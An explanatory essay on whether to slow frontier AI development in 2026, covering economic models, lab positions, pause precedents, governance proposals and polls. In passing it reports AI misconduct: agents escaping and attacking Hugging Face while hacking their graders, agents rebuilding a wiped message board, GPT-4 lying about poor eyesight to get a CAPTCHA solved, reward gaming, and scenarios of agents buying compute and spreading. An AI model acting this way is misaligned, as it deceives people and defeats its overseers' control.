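The assumption that early safety research protects later models matters even more. If half of the knowledge from that research becomes obsolete over the period, the schedule fails at the central estimate, because it would require safety research to be 7% more productive than Gan inferred. Knowledge could easily become obsolete this quickly. For example, a method for monitoring a model's written reasoning would be of little use for a later model that did not write its reasoning down.

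The percentages therefore change with the inputs, but some conclusions hold. Whatever the other numbers are, a strict ceiling and a firm deadline can't both be guaranteed unless safety research reaches some minimum productivity. As long as compute keeps growing, a company can make up part of the time lost to a pause, and a paused country has less and less time to respond to cheating. Moving compute into safety research early lowers the risk in all ten versions of the single-company model, though the benefit varies more than fourfold for a fixed division of compute.

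Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would also reduce what customers lose from a delay. If a government knew that this productivity was at least as high as Gan inferred, the company could spend 7.5 months on safety research instead of 12 and then give 39% of its compute to customers. Customers would lose about 4% of the value of services over five years instead of 13%, although they would still lose about half of the value in the first two years.

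## Arguments and expert judgement for and against slowing down

The economic models depend on the chance of catastrophe and the speed at which safety research reduces it, and nobody has measured either. People therefore have to rely on argument, precedent and expert opinion when deciding whether to slow AI. Several leading developers have changed their position since 2023, mostly towards slowing down.

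### How positions moved from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to write shared safety rules during the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter was published. No leading developer announced a pause in response. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), critics observed that some executives who signed that year's open letters could have paused the work themselves.

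Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the idea of slowing down "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

Safety research in 2023 only partly depended on having stronger models. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA by falsely claiming to have poor eyesight, and Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for safety research in 2022. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter also wanted time for regulators and auditors to prepare, which did not require stronger models. But researchers could not have studied groups of agents working together to evade controls in 2023, because no model could do that yet.

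In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, with a way to check that rivals had stopped. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that OpenAI took a different position that week, arguing that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

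By late July the two companies were closer. Both endorsed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Its signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked for the means to slow down later, whereas the signatories of 2023 had wanted an immediate pause. A later copy has 1,386 signatures and includes a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the plan works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

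In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken out and attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal judgement. Altman and Musk backed the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with its direction. In July, the AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

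### Time for safety research

Amodei mainly argues that today's models are strong enough to show researchers how alignment fails but too weak to cause a catastrophe. This period will end because capability is rising, so he says developers should prolong it. He thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

His own case against the 2023 pause provides a good reply. If GPT-4 was too weak for researchers to learn much from it about today's models, they may also learn little from today's models about those of 2028. The argument therefore works only if lessons from one generation still apply to the next.

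In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then both at OpenAI, described an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the software that graded them, which is a far more dangerous version of the same failure. Researchers could study this problem in a weak system, but ten years later they still had not solved it. More time clearly helps researchers find such problems, but it is less certain to produce solutions.

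This argument supports delaying the next model while researchers keep access to current ones. It does not support delaying the release of the current model, because that would keep outside researchers from studying it and would not postpone the next one.

### Time to adapt

New abilities do less harm if people have prepared for them, and preparation takes time. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings*. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI.

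Security teams can use a release delay of a few months, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. Courts, schools and regulators need longer, and they learn mostly from seeing what happens when people use a model. Slower development is therefore more useful to them than a long delay before each release.

Critics doubt that institutions would use the time a delay would give them. Congress passed no law regulating frontier models in the three and a half years after the 2023 letter, despite repeated warnings from experts. Legislators often act only after something has gone wrong, so a delay that prevents incidents may also remove the pressure to prepare. This is a stronger reason to attach deadlines and specific tasks to a delay than to reject one, since institutions that prepare slowly would be even further behind if AI progressed faster.

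### Errors that cannot be undone

If a mistake could permanently end human control over AI, and most of the benefits would still arrive after a delay, it makes sense to wait while the danger is unclear. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how control might be lost for good, with agents earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

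*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case on a small scale at OpenAI. The company wiped a message board its agents had set up, and the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Staff could still stop the agents. This happened during internal training and tests, so delaying release would not have prevented it.

Researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are guesses about different periods and conditions, so averaging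 them would be meaningless.

Waiting also causes permanent losses. Someone who dies before a treatment arrives can't benefit from it later, and a country that loses its lead may never regain it. Both sides therefore have to estimate how large the losses would be, because irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to slow down.

### Rivals who carry on

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Leavy (2026) makes the same objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection depends on two premises, that China would keep advancing while American companies waited and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

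The first premise matters more for long delays than for short ones. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by roughly four to seven months, so a 90-day wait would probably preserve an American lead, but a two-year pause might not. The objection applies mainly to delays in development, for the reasons given earlier.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but argues that Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. These points are a good answer to people who treat any lead as decisive, but even a short lead could be dangerous in hacking, where a few months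 with a better model might be enough to break into important systems.

An agreement with China would remove the problem, but Amodei thinks a broad global agreement is unlikely. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, argues that his language makes one less likely, because China will not want to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than the American-Soviet negotiations. Inspectors could count missiles, but a forbidden training run may look much like permitted work in the same data centre.

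### Lost benefits and the drug-approval precedent

According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), opponents of new rules argue that AI already speeds up drug discovery, widens access to legal and medical expertise, and helps small businesses compete. If better models would do more of this, delaying them means that people lose money, go without help and sometimes die. Amodei takes this argument seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

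Economists have tried to measure the same trade-off for medicines. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 cases are known in the United States, where doctors had handed out trial samples. Congress made approval much stricter in 1962.

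Later studies concluded that the FDA had become too slow. In 1985 Dale Gieringer estimated that its delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while its extra caution compared with other countries prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster approval gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew.

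The 1992 law suggests that regulators can shorten a delay by hiring more people, without accepting weaker evidence. A government that required tests of frontier models could do the same. But the totals for drugs are a poor guide to the worst risks from AI. A regulator can withdraw a harmful drug, which mostly harms the people who took it or their children, whereas a loss of control over AI might harm everyone and be impossible to reverse.

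The comparison also fits release delays much better than development delays. A drug company can work on its next drug while it waits for approval of the last one, but a delay in AI development also postpones later models and any benefits they would have brought.

Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people, so even a small reduction in its probability could outweigh the deaths caused by a delay. As a rough illustration, suppose a one-year delay leads to 1 million deaths because cures arrive later. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.012 percentage points. If it leads to 30 million deaths, about half of all deaths in a year, the threshold is 0.36 points. Both thresholds are far below Hubinger's 10%. However, a delay might not reduce the risk, and could increase it if a less careful developer took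 the lead.

The number of lives lost to a short delay is probably nearer the lower figure. New drugs spend years in clinical trials, so delaying a model by 90 days does not necessarily delay a drug by 90 days. Medical researchers can also keep using existing models in the meantime.

If AI development slowed down, some workers would lose a tool that makes them more productive, and others would keep their jobs for longer. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he fears self-driving trucks will replace drivers like him (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

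### Concentrated power, evasion and wasted time

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has long argued that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was damaging startups. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had used the same term for the legislation Amodei outlined in a second essay, on 30 November. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and long waits for approval, and they have the most influence over how officials write the rules. Small companies may find it too expensive to compete.

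Critics of big technology companies make a similar point. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the leading companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An agreement to slow down could indeed protect established companies from competition.

This objection is strong against a licence that every developer must obtain and against private agreements between leading companies. It is weaker against a cap like the one in California's SB 27, which would apply only to the biggest spenders and so help smaller rivals catch up.

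Rules can also concentrate power in the state. An official with the power to block a dangerous model could use it to punish a company that has offended the government, and some critics suspected this motive behind the June order against Anthropic. Published standards and quick court appeals would reduce this risk. But without any rules, a few executives would make the same decisions with even less outside control.

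Another objection is that if developers can train models in secret, those who evade a slowdown will gain on those who obey it. Anthropic raised this problem in June. It applies mainly to rules on development, because a public release cannot be secret. But evasion would have to be easy and common to make a rule useless, and having to hide a large training run will probably slow a developer down.

Developers may also waste a delay. They could spend it on capability research, or accumulate chips and catch up afterwards (the overhang problem described earlier). Amodei's question about 2023, what people would do with the extra time, is a good test for any proposal. Isolating research models from the internet or repairing a known list of flaws is a better answer than a vague promise to work on safety, because an outsider can check whether it has happened.

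### The recombinant DNA halt of 1974

Biologists once paused a promising line of research and used the time well. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other recombinant DNA work could continue.

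Scientists observed the halt voluntarily for seven months. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. They banned the most dangerous experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. Biologists also developed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

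The feared epidemics did not happen, and the NIH later relaxed its rules as evidence of safety accumulated. The halt did little visible harm to the field. Scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the FDA approved it for patients in 1982.

The halt lasted about as long as the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted for AI. But it covered a few well-defined experiments, and the scientists could make later work safer by using weakened bacteria. Nobody can list in advance the training runs that will produce a dangerous model, and AI has no equivalent of the weakened bacteria.

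The biologists also faced much less competition. Most worked at public institutions, and the NIH could withhold grants from those who ignored its guidelines. Genentech, the company that first made human insulin with the technique, was not founded until 1976. By contrast, Anthropic's computing agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Investors who have committed that much money expect rapid progress.

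The precedent is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for predicting whether companies would join one. It supports a narrow halt with a definite task and an end date. OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September also had a specific problem to fix, but the biologists debated their rules at a meeting with lawyers and journalists, and a public agency then revised them.

### Who should decide

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He thinks Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He therefore argues that government should write and enforce the rules.

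Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside a company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. If the evaluators earn far less than that, they will eventually want jobs at the company they are evaluating. If they earn as much, their pay will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Public funding and a ban on joining the company for some years afterwards would partly answer this objection but make it harder to recruit good evaluators.

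Sacks and Karpf both distrust rules that AI companies help to write. Karpf wants stronger public enforcement, while Sacks presented September's voluntary White House accord as companies taking responsibility for safety. Sacks is right that a badly designed law could protect the largest companies, but a voluntary accord lets those same companies decide how careful to be.

Rosenbacke and colleagues leave aside how fast AI should develop and ask who has the authority to stop it. They want every developer, investor, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

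- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way of stopping that someone has used or tested. Companies would also publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. A company could start publishing these answers on its own, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. The paper's later steps, a contract and then a law, would give an outsider the power to stop the work.

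By this standard, OpenAI's halt in September partly answers the first question by showing that the company could stop. It is a weaker answer to the second, since no outsider could have prevented OpenAI from restarting. Authority to stop is also useless if nobody recognises the danger. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July, so a named person with the power to stop the tests would probably not have used it in May.

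In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, only 31% of American adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### What the public and researchers think

In the same poll, conducted from 24 to 28 September, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Overall, 64% said "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the main reason officials give for not slowing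 down.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. But a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a stricter plan, according to Common Dreams. The plan, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator has set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The poll question combined the temporary pause with the permanent ban, so the result does not show how many people would support each one separately.

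AI researchers seem to have become more supportive of slowing down. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 researchers what rate of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In a survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

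Answers to the 2023 question also depend heavily on what respondents assume. A researcher might welcome a slowdown that affected everyone but oppose one that affected only American companies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the same survey for questions that may have favoured alarming answers, though responses on speed were evenly divided.

Surveys about AI risk disagree partly because they recruit different experts. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 272 international experts rated catastrophic AI risks far above the levels society normally tolerates. A University College London team surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and found much less alarm. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) concludes that most are not focused on threats to humanity's survival. The paper on that survey, *What are AI researchers worried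 about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), finds that researchers and the public rank the risks similarly but differ more about the benefits. The London survey came before the escapes of summer 2026, so opinions may have changed since.

Where researchers work also affects their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies. Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress, and their employers benefit from that belief.

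That gap may be narrowing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an expert meeting in October, explains that university researchers learned to distrust speculation about the future after earlier periods of broken promises. Many remain cautious, but they now find it very hard to name a task they are sure AI won't be able to do soon.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

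Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Bessent and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China, so they disagree largely about how far American companies could slow down without losing the lead. Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone accepted that a year's delay would lead to a million more deaths but reduce the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%. Someone might still object to letting identifiable patients die to reduce an uncertain danger. Someone else might reply that no company has the right to impose a 4% risk on people who never agreed to it.

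| Argument | What it is about | Dispute about facts | Dispute about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs time | Development | Whether lessons from current models apply to later ones | How safe is safe enough |
| People need time to adapt | Release for security teams, development for slower institutions | Whether they would use the time | How much disruption is acceptable |
| Some errors are permanent | Development, including internal use | How likely a permanent loss of control is | How much future generations count |
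| Rivals will not stop | Development | How quickly rivals would catch up | Whether a Chinese lead is worse than a higher risk of losing control |
| People lose benefits | Release first, development over longer periods | How much later the benefits would arrive | How to weigh patients today against people a catastrophe would harm |
| Power becomes concentrated | Mostly licences for release and agreements between companies | Which rules favour large companies | Whether companies or officials deserve more trust |
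| Developers will evade the rules | Mostly development | How often inspectors would catch them | How much burden on honest developers is fair |
| The time may be wasted | Both | What developers and governments would do with it | Who should bear the cost of waiting |

People often combine the two kinds of dispute in a single number. A researcher who says that a 10% risk justifies a pause is making both an estimate and a moral judgement. Another researcher could accept that estimate but oppose a pause, or put the risk at only 1% and still support one.
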